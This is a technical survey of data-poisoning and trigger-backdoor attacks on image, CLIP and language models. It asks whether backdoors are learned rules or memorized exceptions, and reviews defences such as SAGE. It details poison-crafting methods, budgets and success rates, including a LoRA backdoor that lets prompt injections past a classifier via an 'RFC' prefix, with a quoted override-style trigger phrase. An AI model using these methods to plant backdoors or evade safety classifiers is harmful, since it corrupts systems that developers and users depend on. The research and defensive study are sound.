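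score(x) = Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(τ s(x, x<sub>j</sub>)) v<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(τ s(x, x<sub>j</sub>))

Here s is the cosine similarity between two images' features, and v<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the expert identified image j as a poison and 0 if it is clean. The number τ controls how strongly the average favours the most similar images. Suppose the expert has checked one poison and one clean image, and τ is 10. A training image with a similarity of 0.7 to the poison and 0.5 to the clean image then scores 0.88, so it is probably a poison.

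On CIFAR-10, the SAGE defense held the success rates of the feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching attacks to at most 5% while discarding less than 2% of the training data. SAGE doesn't use the target, and the network it uses for comparison never trains on the poisoned data. It detects that the poisons resemble each other, which they would do even if the attacked network had memorized nothing.

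The lower success rates show that the attacks depend on the poisons as a group. An attack that teaches a rule would fail in the same way, because a model can't learn a rule from poisons it never trains on. SAGE's success is therefore consistent with either a memorized exception or a learned rule. Han and colleagues also tested SAGE on four clean-label trigger backdoors, and it was the only defence in their comparison that suppressed them without discarding too much of the training data.

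## Is a trigger backdoor a rule?

A trigger backdoor works on inputs that the network never trained on, but this doesn't prove that the network learned a rule. It could also handle new triggered inputs by comparing them with the poisoned examples it memorized. And a network that has learned a rule may still apply it only to the exact trigger it saw in training. Researchers often treat success on new inputs as evidence of a learned rule. *Mithridates* (2023), a paper on making training pipelines resist backdoors, contrasts backdoors, which generalize, with targeted attacks, which are only meant to make the network memorize training data.

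### New images with the trained trigger

Gu and colleagues poisoned a classifier of handwritten digits by copying randomly chosen training images, brightening one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, changing its label and adding the copies to the training set. They had checked that this corner is always dark in ordinary images, so no digit would carry the trigger by accident.

In one version of the attack, the pixel made the network label one digit as another, such as a 1 as a 5. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs. For every pair, the network gave the attacker's chosen label to at least 99.91% of the triggered test images, none of which were in the training set.

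In another version, the network learned to label any digit with the pixel as the next digit up, so it had to recognize both the digit and the pixel. It failed on 0.56% of triggered images on average, close to its error of 0.48% on ordinary ones. Although a single network of the usual design learned this task, Gu and colleagues compare it to running two classifiers side by side, one with the true labels and one with the shifted labels, and using a pixel detector to choose between them.

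These backdoors pass the unseen-input test, and the attacker doesn't need to add poisons for each new image. But an exemplar-based network could pass too. The shifted version's training set contained brightened copies of digits from every class, so a network could classify a new brightened 4 correctly just because it looks like the brightened 4s in the training data.

Some evidence suggests that the networks contain a separate trigger detector. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of the digit networks that seemed to respond only to the trigger. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign networks, but three groups of units in the last convolutional layer were active, on average, only when the sticker was present.

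### Why the trigger outweighs the rest of the picture

The first-order influence formula shows how a network can learn to rely on the trigger. When only the last layer is trained, a gradient step on one image changes the loss on another in proportion to the inner product of their feature vectors.

Suppose a stickered bag's feature vector is the sum of a part c that comes from the bag and a part s that comes from the sticker. Suppose also that the sticker uses features that bags don't, so the inner product of s with any bag's c is zero. For a new stickered bag x and a poison i, the inner product is then

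(c<sub>x</sub> + s) · (c<sub>i</sub> + s) = c<sub>x</sub> · c<sub>i</sub> + ‖s‖²

If the network makes similar errors on all the stickered bags, one small step on each of m poisons changes the new bag's loss for the label "safe" by approximately

−αE [m‖s‖² + Σ<sub>i</sub> c<sub>x</sub> · c<sub>i</sub>]

Here α is the step size and E is the inner product of the errors. E is positive because the network initially gives "safe" too low a probability on both the poisons and the new bag. The sticker adds the same positive amount for every poison. The contents add a positive amount when poison i resembles the new bag and a negative amount when it differs, so these amounts largely cancel across the poisons.

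For example, suppose ‖s‖² is 1 and each c<sub>x</sub> · c<sub>i</sub> is 3 or −3 with equal probability. With a single poison, the contents matter three times as much as the sticker, and the poison acts much like a mislabelled scan. With 100 poisons, the sticker contributes 100, while the contents typically add up to about 30 in either direction, because a sum of random signs typically grows only with the square root of their number. With 10,000 poisons, the sticker contributes 10,000 and the contents about 300. If a new bag has no sticker, only the contents contribute.

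The contents of the poisoned images cancel less well if they all show suitcases, because the features suitcases share also add up. But the training set also contains many correctly labelled dangerous suitcases without stickers, and training on them pushes the suitcase features back towards "dangerous", while no clean image counteracts the effect of the sticker.

This calculation assumes the network already represents the sticker separately from the bag. In a network trained from scratch, the earlier layers have to learn that representation, and the gradients change as they do.

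*BackdoorBench* provides indirect evidence that poison gradients add up. For each parameter, it divides the squared mean of the gradient across examples by the variance, so a high ratio means that the examples push the parameter in similar directions. In tests on CIFAR-10 with the Blended attack, which lays a faint trigger over the whole image, the ratio was much higher for poisons than for clean images at every poison budget and trigger strength. However, the poisons all had the same label, while the clean images had ten, and *BackdoorBench* attributes the higher ratio to this shared label. A comparison with clean images of a single class would show how much the trigger itself contributes.

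### How fast networks learn the trigger

*BackdoorBench* usually found that the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones, and faster still with more poisoned images or a stronger trigger. With enough poisoned images and a strong enough trigger, the network was also less likely to forget one, that is, to give it the trained label after one pass through the data and a different label after the next. If the network had to memorize the poisoned images as hundreds of unrelated mislabelled pictures, it would probably fit them later than the clean images, since nothing else in the data would support their labels.

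According to the benchmark, networks first learn the simple link from trigger to class and then the harder links from objects to classes. The exception was the small patch used in *BadNets*. The loss fell more slowly on those poisons than on clean images, although the finished network still gave most new triggered images the adversarial label. The likely reason, according to the benchmark, is that the patch is too small to survive the random changes developers make to images during training.

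Learning speed can't show whether a network has learned a rule or stored examples. The patch took longer to learn but still worked on new images. A network would quickly learn a hundred copies of one mislabelled scan of a bag, because each copy reinforces the others, but it would learn only about that bag.

### Is a trigger just another feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger is a feature like any other. A network learns that a red square means "dog" the same way it learns that certain ears mean "cat". They point out that a natural object such as a hat can serve as the trigger, and conclude that nobody can tell triggers from ordinary features without assumptions about the data or the attack.

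They define a feature φ as any function that gives 1 for images that have the feature and 0 for all others. The feature's support is the set of training images for which φ is 1. To measure its effect, they define g<sub>φ</sub>(k) as the network's average output on an image with the feature when exactly k training images have it and the image being tested is not one of them. The feature's strength is the effect of one more such training image:

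s<sub>φ</sub>(k) = g<sub>φ</sub>(k + 1) − g<sub>φ</sub>(k)

To estimate these quantities, Khaddaj and colleagues added a small red square to a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and gave them all the same label. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, so that the number of poisoned images varied around 250. They measured the margin by which each network favoured an image's training label over the alternatives. On triggered images that a network had not trained on, the margin rose steadily with the number of poisoned images, but on clean images it did not change.

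With 5% of the data poisoned, a random half contained about 1,250 poisons, and adding more no longer changed the margin. The effect returned when each network was trained on only 30% of the data, which contained about 750 poisons. On the dependence test, the backdoor therefore behaves like an ideal sticker rule once there are enough poisons. A network trained on the full dataset with 5% poisoned classified only 12.9% of triggered test images correctly, close to the 10% expected if every image received the adversarial label. Leaving out one poison would hardly change the label the network gives that poison, so its memorization score in Feldman's sense would be close to zero.

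Copies of a mislabelled scan also have low memorization scores, but these poisons showed different objects and still reinforced one another. Khaddaj and colleagues used this reinforcement to detect the poisons. Their method estimates how much each training image raises the margin on every other image, and looks for groups of images that strongly raise one another's margins. In one test with a poisoning budget of 1.5%, removing the 10% of training images that the method scored highest raised accuracy on triggered test images from 19.9% to 85.1%.

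But their definition of a feature is too broad to show that the network has learned a rule. A function that outputs 1 only for the smuggler's bag is also a feature. If only one training scan has this feature, its strength is undefined, because no scan with the feature remains when that one is left out. If two almost identical mislabelled scans have it, its strength at k = 0 is the influence of one scan on the other, which could be very large. A feature can therefore be strong even when the network has only memorized the bag from two scans.

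The trigger could also be a feature without being a rule, because the network might use it only as one part of an image's overall similarity to the poisons. The new-combination test addresses this possibility.

### Moving the trigger to another class

One could test the scanner by putting a sticker that appeared only on suitcases in training on a dangerous guitar case and checking whether the scanner lets it through. Gu and colleagues' results for digit pairs don't provide such a test, because they cover only triggered images of the digit that the attack was meant to change. For example, they don't show whether a pixel that turned a 1 into a 5 also changed how the model classified a 7.

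*Demon in the Variant* (2019), a study of how to detect backdoors, found that conventional poisoning produces source-agnostic backdoors, which work on images from any class. In the features of a poisoned network, triggered images formed a group clearly separate from normal images, and their position depended mostly on the trigger. If that also holds when the attacker poisons a single class, the sticker should work on guitar cases too, as the rule account predicts.

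An experiment by Gu and colleagues supports this with sign classes from another country. They trained a network on US traffic signs so that a yellow square made it choose a wrong class. They then kept its convolutional layers, which compute the features, and trained the remaining layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The square lowered accuracy on Swedish signs from 74.9% to 61.6%. On a network first trained on clean US signs, it lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

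They then multiplied the input weights of the units that had seemed to detect the trigger by 20 and repeated the Swedish training. The drop in accuracy caused by the square grew from 13 to 23 percentage points, though accuracy on clean signs also fell to 68.3%. Those units had therefore learned to respond to the square on signs that the attacker never poisoned. However, the experiment measured errors in general, not how often the square produced a particular label.

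*Demon in the Variant* also introduced an attack that limits the trigger to one class. The attacker adds stickered suitcases labelled "safe", as before, but also stickered bags of other kinds with their correct labels. The scanner now trains on stickered guitar cases labelled "dangerous", so it can't fit the data using the sticker alone.

A simple rule still fits. Suppose a dangerous bag gets 1 point for being a suitcase and 1 point for having a sticker, and the scanner passes the bag if it has more than 1.5 points. The scanner passes a stickered suitcase, which has 2 points, and stops a stickered guitar case or an unstickered suitcase, which each have 1. The network needs only one more feature than before. An exemplar-based scanner would give the same answers, because the new guitar case resembles the stickered guitar cases it was trained on.

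The limited trigger is therefore compatible with both accounts, but it shows that the attacker can set a backdoor's scope by choosing which triggered images to label correctly. Conventional backdoors may be broader partly because their training data contains no examples that would narrow them.

### What spare capacity can explain

The argument that a backdoor is memorized starts from the network's ability to fit examples that contradict everything else it has learned. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) developed a theory of this ability for binary classifiers.

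Let h* be the classifier that labels every input correctly, D the distribution of ordinary inputs, and H the family of classifiers that training can produce. The family can memorize k sets on top of h* if there are k non-overlapping, non-empty sets of inputs X<sub>1</sub> to X<sub>k</sub> such that, for every choice of labels b<sub>1</sub> to b<sub>k</sub>, some classifier ĥ in H meets two conditions:

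- ĥ(x) = b<sub>i</sub> for every x in X<sub>i</sub>
- Pr<sub>x∼D</sub>[ĥ(x) = h*(x)] = 1

The memorization capacity is the largest such k. The second condition means that ĥ never errs on ordinary inputs, except possibly on some that have zero probability.

For a backdoor, each set consists of the inputs made by adding a given trigger to inputs of the class that the attacker wants mislabelled. Manoj and Blum's main result is that an attack exists if the capacity for such sets is at least 1, and that no attack can meet their criteria if it is 0. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k triggers at once and choose a label for each. They assume that training finds a classifier with the fewest possible errors on the training set.

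Linear classifiers are the simplest example. If inputs have d features but ordinary data occupy only s dimensions of that space, the capacity is at least d − s. The attacker can use any shift perpendicular to the ordinary data as a trigger.

The scanner from the worked example on feature collision has two features, and the second is zero for nearly every ordinary bag, so d = 2 and s = 1. Suppose a sticker adds 3 to the second feature. The attacker adds a stickered dangerous bag at (−2, 3), labelled "safe", to the same two ordinary training bags. Training the same way now gives weights of about (0.5, 0.67).

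| Bag | Features | Label in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless bag | (2, 0) | safe | 1 |
| Ordinary dangerous bag | (−2, 0) | dangerous | −1 |
| Poison with sticker | (−2, 3) | safe | 1 |
| New dangerous bag | (−3, 0) | never in training | −1.5 |
| The same bag with sticker | (−3, 3) | never in training | 0.5 |

The sticker works on bags the scanner has never seen, and ordinary bags keep their scores. But the feature-collision attack used the same spare dimension to get a single smuggler's bag through, so we can't tell from the existence of that dimension whether the network has learned about one bag or about a sticker.

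Both attacks need spare capacity. Manoj and Blum show that this capacity is zero for linear classifiers with a boundary through the origin when ordinary inputs cover a convex region without gaps, because any turn of the boundary would mislabel some of those inputs. Data with many features, such as images, probably leave far more spare capacity.

Their use of "memorize" also differs from Feldman's, because one unit of capacity covers a whole set of inputs, which may be infinite. Memorizing the set of all stickered dangerous bags as "safe" has the same effect on those bags as learning that a sticker means "safe".

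The number of poisons in their theorem fits the rule account as well. The attacker needs on the order of

(VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε

poisons, where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, δ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and VC(H) is a standard measure of how complex the family of classifiers is. Manoj and Blum use an expression of the same form for the number of clean examples needed to learn the ordinary task. It doesn't depend on how many stickered bags the smugglers later send through, or on how much clean data the developers have. The poisons serve as the training set for a second task, and the attack works because the network generalizes from them.

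### Memorizing an element of a text

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, argue that language models memorize the trigger rather than the poisoned texts that contain it. They call this element-wise memorization. An element can be a word, phrase, clause, sentence structure or writing style, and an attacker can use any of these as the trigger.

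By their definition, a model has β-memorization of a trigger element e and a label y<sub>t</sub> if, for every text x that lacks the element and that the model doesn't already label y<sub>t</sub>,

Pr[M(x ⊕ e) = y<sub>t</sub>] ≥ β

Here M is the model and x ⊕ e is the text with the element added. If β is 0.95, adding the trigger word to any such text has at least a 95% chance of changing the label.

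This definition covers every text, including those outside the training set, so a model that satisfies it has a rule about the element. The definition is close to the attack success rate, but it sets a minimum for each text instead of averaging across texts. Unlike Feldman's score, it doesn't depend on any particular training example. *Mithridates* can therefore contrast backdoors with memorization, and Wang and colleagues can call backdoors memorization, without disagreeing about what the model does.

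Wang and colleagues also connect the strength of this memorization to repetition. The element's duplication frequency is the share of training texts that contain it. They prove that an upper bound on the model's expected error on new triggered texts falls as this frequency rises. This doesn't guarantee that the error itself falls, but their experiments agree with the result.

Repetition alone doesn't create a backdoor. The word "the" is in most English texts but does little to predict their labels. Wang and colleagues' defence therefore lists the most frequent elements and tests whether adding each one to other texts produces a fixed label. If it does, the defence removes the training texts that contain that element. In their tests, this reduced the average attack success rate by a factor of 8.34 and accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.85%. The defence depends on the trigger being the same, or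 nearly the same, in all the poisoned texts.

### When the trigger changes too

All these tests vary the content and keep the trigger fixed. A scanner that passes any bag with a yellow square sticker might stop the same bag if the sticker is orange or on the other side.

*BackdoorBench* tested this on CIFAR-10 by training networks with a patch in one place and testing them with it in another. A patch placed in the top left corner during training also worked in the top right, but not in either bottom corner. Developers often mirror images at random during training, which would move a top-left patch to the top right, so the network may have trained on both positions. The pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100. Triggers generally still worked under more variation when the attacker used more poisons.

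The benchmark also varied the opacity of a blended trigger and the strength of a signal added to the whole image. Triggers above a certain strength usually worked, and fainter ones often failed. Networks trained on a faint trigger tolerated changes better than those trained on a strong one.

In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to make a backdoor tolerate much larger changes. The attacker poisons the data with a single trigger but uses a family of other triggers after training, and designs all of them on a substitute network with data the victim doesn't use. In the main test, they poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and changed the labels of the poisoned images.

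| Trigger at test time | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained trigger | 99.5% |
| Variants designed to have similar features to the trained trigger | 97.1% |
| Random variants within the chosen directions, filtered for similar features | 93.5% |
| Random variants within the chosen directions, unfiltered | 75.0% |
| Variants outside the chosen directions | 10.1% |

The "directions" are a limited set of ways the attacker may vary the trigger. For variants outside this set, Feng and colleagues describe the success rate as close to chance, which is 10% with ten classes. But an accurate network would give the adversarial label to far fewer than 10% of ordinary images from other classes. Those variants may therefore still have had a small effect, or the test may have included images that already belonged to the adversarial class.

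Feng and colleagues explain the results by distance in feature space. Suppose the adversarial label's score exceeds the next highest score by γ at the average feature vector of images with the trained trigger. If no score can change by more than L per unit of distance, this lead can shrink by at most 2L per unit. Any triggered image whose feature vector is within γ/(2L) of the average therefore gets the adversarial label. For example, if γ = 6 and L = 1, that distance is 3 units.

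This looks like exemplar-based generalization applied to triggers, because a new trigger works if its features are close to those of the trained one. But such closeness is sufficient, not necessary, and a network that uses only one property of the trigger could show the same pattern. Feng and colleagues also designed the trained trigger so that a family of unseen triggers would work. When they tested earlier attacks on similar families, most lost more of their success than the new attack did.

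Text triggers make it easier to see which part of the trigger a model uses. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studies backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of added weights that developers train while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The adapter made a small Qwen 2.5 model classify prompts as harmless or as injections, which are written to take control of a language model. Lelle took injections from the training set, put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" (a reference to a numbered internet standards document) in front of them, labeled them "benign", and added them to the 546 clean examples.

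With 10 poisons, the trigger got 1.7% of unseen injections past the classifier, and with 25 it got all of them through. Lelle then tested 42 prefixes in ten categories, including the original trigger. The table gives the average share of injections that the model labelled benign.

| Prefix | 15 poisons | 20 poisons | 25 poisons | 50 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained trigger | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
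| Other RFC citations with a section number | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Other authorities with a section number | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| Section number only | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The model mostly learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number. With 50 poisons, citing a different RFC worked almost as well as the original, but citing an ISO standard in the same form usually failed. Lelle had expected the model to learn a broader pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number.

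The backdoor was narrower with fewer poisons. At 20 poisons, new RFC citations worked about half as often as the trained trigger. Lelle suggests that the model first learns something close to the literal phrase and later reorganizes around the RFC token. A simpler possibility is that new citations activate the same internal signal a little less strongly. They would then often fail when the trained trigger barely works, but succeed when it works by a wide margin.

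Models also differed in which part of the trigger they learned. When Lelle repeated the attack on Llama 3.2, another small language model, it responded to almost any prefix that started with a lowercase "per". The average success rate was 90% for these prefixes and 5% for others. Every poison had contained both "per" and "RFC", so the training data didn't favor either. As in Dasgupta and colleagues' cue-conflict condition, which feature the model learned reflects its own bias.

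With a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the Qwen model learned to respond to a combination of several words. The backdoor still worked when the verb or the ending changed, but not when the capitalization changed, and no other category of prefix activated it.

With 50 poisons, the trained citation made the Qwen model accept every injection in the test set, including ones unlike any of the poisoned prompts, but a citation of another authority in the same form worked only 17% of the time. These results come from one preprint on small models and a single task, but like the image experiments, they show that a backdoor can work across a wide range of contents and only a narrow range of triggers. In such a case, the network has learned a rule that the contents don't matter once the trigger is present. What counts as the trigger may still depend on close similarity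 to the one phrase or pattern in the poisons.

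## The same methods and models used for both attacks

The single-target attacks and trigger backdoors compared so far mostly differ in both the attacker's goal and how the attacker makes the poisons. Two later attacks help separate the method from the goal because they use feature collision and gradient matching to plant a trigger.

### Colliding with stickered images

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, adapted feature collision. Their attacker picks a source class, such as dangerous suitcases, and wants its images to get the adversarial label whenever they carry the trigger. Let x<sub>s</sub> be a picture of one dangerous suitcase and T(x<sub>s</sub>) the same picture with a sticker. The attacker starts from a picture of a harmless bag and looks for

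x<sub>p</sub> = argmin<sub>x</sub> ‖h(x) − h(T(x<sub>s</sub>))‖², with no pixel changed by more than ε

This objective replaces the original target with T(x<sub>s</sub>), and replaces the penalty for moving away from the base image with a fixed cap on how much each pixel can change. With one suitcase picture and one sticker position, it is still a single-target attack, and the target is the picture with the sticker on it. Saha and colleagues expected such a poison to work only for that picture with the sticker in that place.

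To plant a backdoor, they make K poisons together and repeat three steps thousands of times:

1. Their program draws K random pictures from the source class and puts the sticker at a random place on each.
2. It pairs each poison with the nearest stickered picture in feature space that doesn't already have a partner.
3. It moves each poison's pixels one step in the direction that brings its features closer to its partner's, and trims any change above ε.

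The partners change every round, so a poison can't settle next to one particular suitcase and can only move towards the general region of stickered suitcases.

Saha and colleagues tested this on ten random pairs of ImageNet classes. For each pair, they retrained the last layer of AlexNet, an early image network, on 800 clean pictures per class plus 100 poisons, each altered by at most 16 steps per pixel. The sticker covered less than 2% of the picture. On new source-class pictures with the sticker, accuracy was 98.7% for clean networks and 43.7% for poisoned ones, so the poisoned networks gave about 56% of these pictures the adversarial label. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 99.3% to 98.2%.

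The single-target attack needed one poison to make the model misclassify one picture of a fish, and it succeeded 100% of the time on a similar two-class task. The backdoor needed a hundred poisons and worked on only about half of the pictures with the sticker, but it worked on pictures the attacker had never used.

Saha and colleagues found that their poisons, which contain no visible sticker, worked almost as well as those of Gu and colleagues, which are stickered source images with the wrong label. With 100 poisons, accuracy on stickered pictures was 42.4% for the visible attack and 43.7% for the hidden one. With 400 poisons, it was 22.3% and 21.4%.

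The frozen layers explain why hiding the sticker weakens the attack so little. The last layer receives only a picture's feature vector. If a poison collides perfectly with a stickered suitcase, the last layer trains on the same numbers and label as if the attacker had mislabelled the stickered suitcase. Likewise, a perfect collision with a single target gives the last layer the same data as a mislabelled target. Feature collision therefore lets an attacker disguise mislabelled examples, and what the network learns depends on which examples the attacker disguises.

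The attack weakened when the trigger had to work on more varied pictures. In a task with 20 classes, 400 poisons led the network to give the adversarial label to 69% of stickered pictures from one source class. When the sticker had to work on every class, the rate was 31%, compared with 5% by chance. Saha and colleagues think that a small set of poisons can't represent such varied pictures in feature space. A network that relied on the sticker alone would respond the same way whatever else was in the picture, so these networks had probably not learned to rely only on the sticker.

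### Matching the gradient of many triggered images

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, made the corresponding change to gradient matching. In the single-target attack, the poisons imitate g<sub>t</sub>, the gradient from training on one target with the adversarial label. Souri and colleagues replace it with an average over K training images from the source class, each with the trigger added:

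g<sub>t</sub> = (1/K) Σ<sub>j</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub> ℓ(T(x<sub>j</sub>), y<sub>adv</sub>; θ)

The rest of the objective stays the same. The attacker still usually alters images from the adversarial class, and none of the poisons contains the trigger.

This substitution alone gave a weak backdoor. On CIFAR-10, with a 1% budget and a cap of 16 steps, it worked on 19% of triggered source images when the trigger stayed in one corner and on 34% when its position varied. Souri and colleagues then altered the training images with the largest gradients instead of randomly chosen ones, and retrained the attacker's own network on the poisoned data four times while making the poisons. The retraining makes the original method less dependent on a network trained only on clean data. With both techniques, the success rate reached 85%.

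The table shows these results next to the most similar single-target results. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained from scratch. The single-target rates are calculated over attacks, and the backdoor rates over triggered images.

| Data | Budget | Limit per pixel | Gradient matching, one target | Sleeper Agent, any triggered source image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 16 steps | 90% | 85% |
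| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 8 steps | 45% to 75% | 37% |
| ImageNet | 0.05% | 8 steps | 80% | 28% |

On CIFAR-10 with the larger limit, 500 poisons therefore changed one prediction in the single-target attack and most predictions for a class of triggered images in the backdoor attack. With the smaller limit, and on ImageNet, the backdoor was harder to plant. The ImageNet comparison is rough because the single-target figure comes from only ten targets.

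The number of poisons affected success similarly for both goals. Sleeper Agent's success rate was 25% with 50 poisons, 72% with 250 and 85% with 500. For single photographs of dogs, Xu and colleagues had measured 26%, 74% and 96% with the same numbers of poisons. The experiments differ in other details, so the close match is partly luck, but a backdoor clearly didn't need many times more poisons than a single target.

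The same kind of defence also has a similar effect on both attacks. Differential privacy stopped single-target gradient matching only with a large loss of accuracy. A defence of the same kind reduced Sleeper Agent's success rate to 13%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy from 92% to 70%.

Switching methods, by contrast, made a large difference. Souri and colleagues tried the hidden trigger attack on networks trained from scratch, with a 1% budget and the same cap of 16 steps, and it worked on about 4% of triggered images. Feature collision also fails on single targets in that setting. So the method largely determines whether an attack works in a given training set-up, but either method can target one input or many.

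Souri and colleagues also drew poisons from all ten classes and kept their correct labels, so many of the poisons must have had labels other than the adversarial one. The trigger still worked on 42% of source images with a 1% poison budget and on 67% with a 3% budget. The network therefore can't simply be giving triggered images the label of the poisons they resemble. The poisons' combined gradient seems to matter more than any single poison's label.

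### What the matched inputs have in common

If the same method can produce either outcome, the difference probably depends on what the matched inputs have in common. Pictures of unrelated bags pull the network's parameters in different directions, while pictures with the same sticker pull them partly in the same direction, and the attacker can match that common part.

To make this precise, write the gradient for each image as a part u that all of them share plus a part r<sub>i</sub> of its own. Suppose that u and all the r<sub>i</sub> are at right angles to one another, that u has squared length a, and that every r<sub>i</sub> has squared length b. If the attacker's poisons perfectly match the average of K such gradients, the cosine between that average and the gradient of one of the K images is

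√((a + b/K) / (a + b))

For a new image of the same kind, which the attacker didn't use, the cosine is

a / √((a + b)(a + b/K))

When the targets have nothing in common, a is zero and the first expression becomes 1/√K, which explains why success rates fall with several unrelated targets. The table compares this case with one in which half of the squared length is shared.

| Images matched | Nothing shared: matched image | Nothing shared: new image | Half shared: matched image | Half shared: new image |
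|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Each additional image weakens the effect on the others and has no effect on new images when the images have nothing in common. If they share a sticker, the effect on each matched image levels off, and the effect on new images rises until the two are nearly equal. At that point it no longer matters whether the attacker used a particular image, which is the unseen-input test's criterion for a rule.

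Published results fit this pattern. Geiping and colleagues matched sixteen images from a single class, with no trigger and a 4% budget. On average, 18% of them got the adversarial label, so belonging to one class evidently wasn't enough for the attack to work on most of them. The closest equivalent with a trigger is the weak version of Souri and colleagues' attack, which leaves out image selection and retraining. With a 1% budget, it changed 34% of the predictions on triggered images that the attacker had not matched.

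The comparison isn't controlled. The sticker covered 6% of each CIFAR-10 picture and could hide part of the object, which might make any picture easier to misclassify. This can't be the main reason Souri and colleagues' attack worked, because the attack had almost no success on clean networks, but it could make poisoned networks easier to fool. A better-controlled experiment would match the same number of source images with and without the sticker, using the same budget and training, and then test both networks on new pictures from the source class.

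Images with the same sticker also don't necessarily share much of their gradient. Souri and colleagues report that success varied greatly between pairs of classes, partly because large objects can dominate a picture even with the trigger on it. In the formula, such objects make b large compared with a, while a bigger sticker should make b smaller compared with a. When Saha and colleagues doubled the sticker's width and height, accuracy on stickered pictures fell from 44% to 12%, although the bigger sticker also hides more of the object.

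### One image-text model, two kinds of poison

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) carried out both attacks on CLIP models, using almost the same poisons. CLIP learns from pictures and their captions. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for each caption, and training brings the lists for matching pairs closer together and pushes the others apart. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and chooses the closest.

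For instance poisoning, Carlini and Terzis added copies of the target picture with captions that describe the adversarial class. If the class was "basketball", they could use training captions that contained that word. The captions had to vary because the model can fit a mismatched pair by moving either the picture towards the caption or the caption towards the picture. With many different captions, it is easier to move the one picture, as the attacker wants.

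To plant a backdoor, they used a different picture for each caption and put the same checkerboard patch on every picture. They call this "the only change" to the attack. Both attacks therefore use wrong captions, so they don't have the difference in labelling that complicates most comparisons between instance poisoning and backdoors.

The single-target attack here puts the mislabelled target itself in the training data, so it is the reference case for a memorized exception. With three poisons among 3 million training pairs, the model gave the target the adversarial label, one of 1,000 possible labels, about 40% of the time. The backdoor succeeded 50% of the time with 300 poisons.

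The single-target attack uses 3 poisons for a 40% chance of changing one prediction, which averages 7.5 poisons per changed prediction. The backdoor uses 300 poisons. If the attacker shows the model N patched pictures, the backdoor changes about N/2 predictions, which is about 600/N poisons per changed prediction.

| Pictures the attacker wants misclassified | Poisons, one target at a time | Poisons, backdoor | Poisons per changed prediction, one target at a time | Poisons per changed prediction, backdoor |
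|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 300 | 7.5 | 600 |
| 80 | 240 | 300 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 7.5 | 0.6 |

For fewer than about 80 pictures, planting a separate exception for each takes fewer poisoned examples than planting a backdoor. Above that, the backdoor takes fewer, and the number needed per picture keeps falling. The test based on how many poisoned examples each additional input requires predicts this pattern if the exceptions are memorized and the backdoor is a learned rule. The calculation assumes that separate targets don't interfere. Carlini and Terzis did plant several in the same model at once, though probably far fewer than a thousand.

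The model also learned to represent patched pictures similarly, whatever else they showed. The cosine similarity between two patched pictures averaged 0.78, compared with typically about 0.1 for two ordinary pictures.

What the network treated as the trigger depended on what the poisons had in common. With 75 poisons, a patch always placed in the top left corner had a clear effect on the similarity between patched pictures, while a patch placed randomly had almost none. With more than about 300 poisons, random placement worked much better, and the trigger then worked anywhere in the picture. Varied positions are harder to learn from a few examples, but with enough examples the network learns to ignore the patch's position.

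A fixed set of 300 poisons had about the same effect whether the training set contained 50,000 pairs or 3 million. One would expect this from Manoj and Blum's theorem, in which the required number of poisons doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. With 75 poisons, the effect weakened once the training set grew beyond a million pairs.

Some backdoor attacks also rely on the poisons' ordinary content to connect them to the adversarial class. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) examines models that learn from unlabelled pictures. The attacker can't attach a wrong label, so the model has to learn both the trigger, which connects the poisons to each other, and their ordinary content, which connects them to the adversarial class. If either dominates, the attack weakens. The loss on these poisons falls about as fast as on clean data, whereas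 *BackdoorBench* found that labelled classifiers usually learn poisons faster than clean data.

### Scoring a backdoor on one picture at a time

The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues seems to be the fairest comparison, because it tests feature collision and the hidden trigger attack with the same data, budgets and pixel limits. When only the last layer was retrained, the hidden trigger attack succeeded in 10% of trials and feature collision in 22%. On networks trained from scratch, both attacks essentially failed, with the hidden trigger attack succeeding in 2.7% of trials.

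In the last-layer test, Schwarzschild and colleagues raised the number of poisons from 25 to 250 without changing the size of the training set. Feature collision's success rate rose from 22% to 93%, but the hidden trigger attack's stayed at 10%. So a method that can plant either kind of exception doesn't plant both equally easily.

The small trigger is one likely reason. The benchmark uses a 5 × 5 pixel patch, while Saha and colleagues used an 8 × 8 patch on pictures of the same size. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the original set-up, the attack succeeded in 69% of trials with the larger patch and 33% with the smaller one. If a small patch contributes little to a picture's features, the poisons share little that the model can learn.

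Each of these trials appears to use a single triggered image. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe adding the patch to the trial's one target image, and they calculate the uncertainty of a success rate p over N trials as √(p(1 − p)/N), the formula for N independent results that each succeed or fail.

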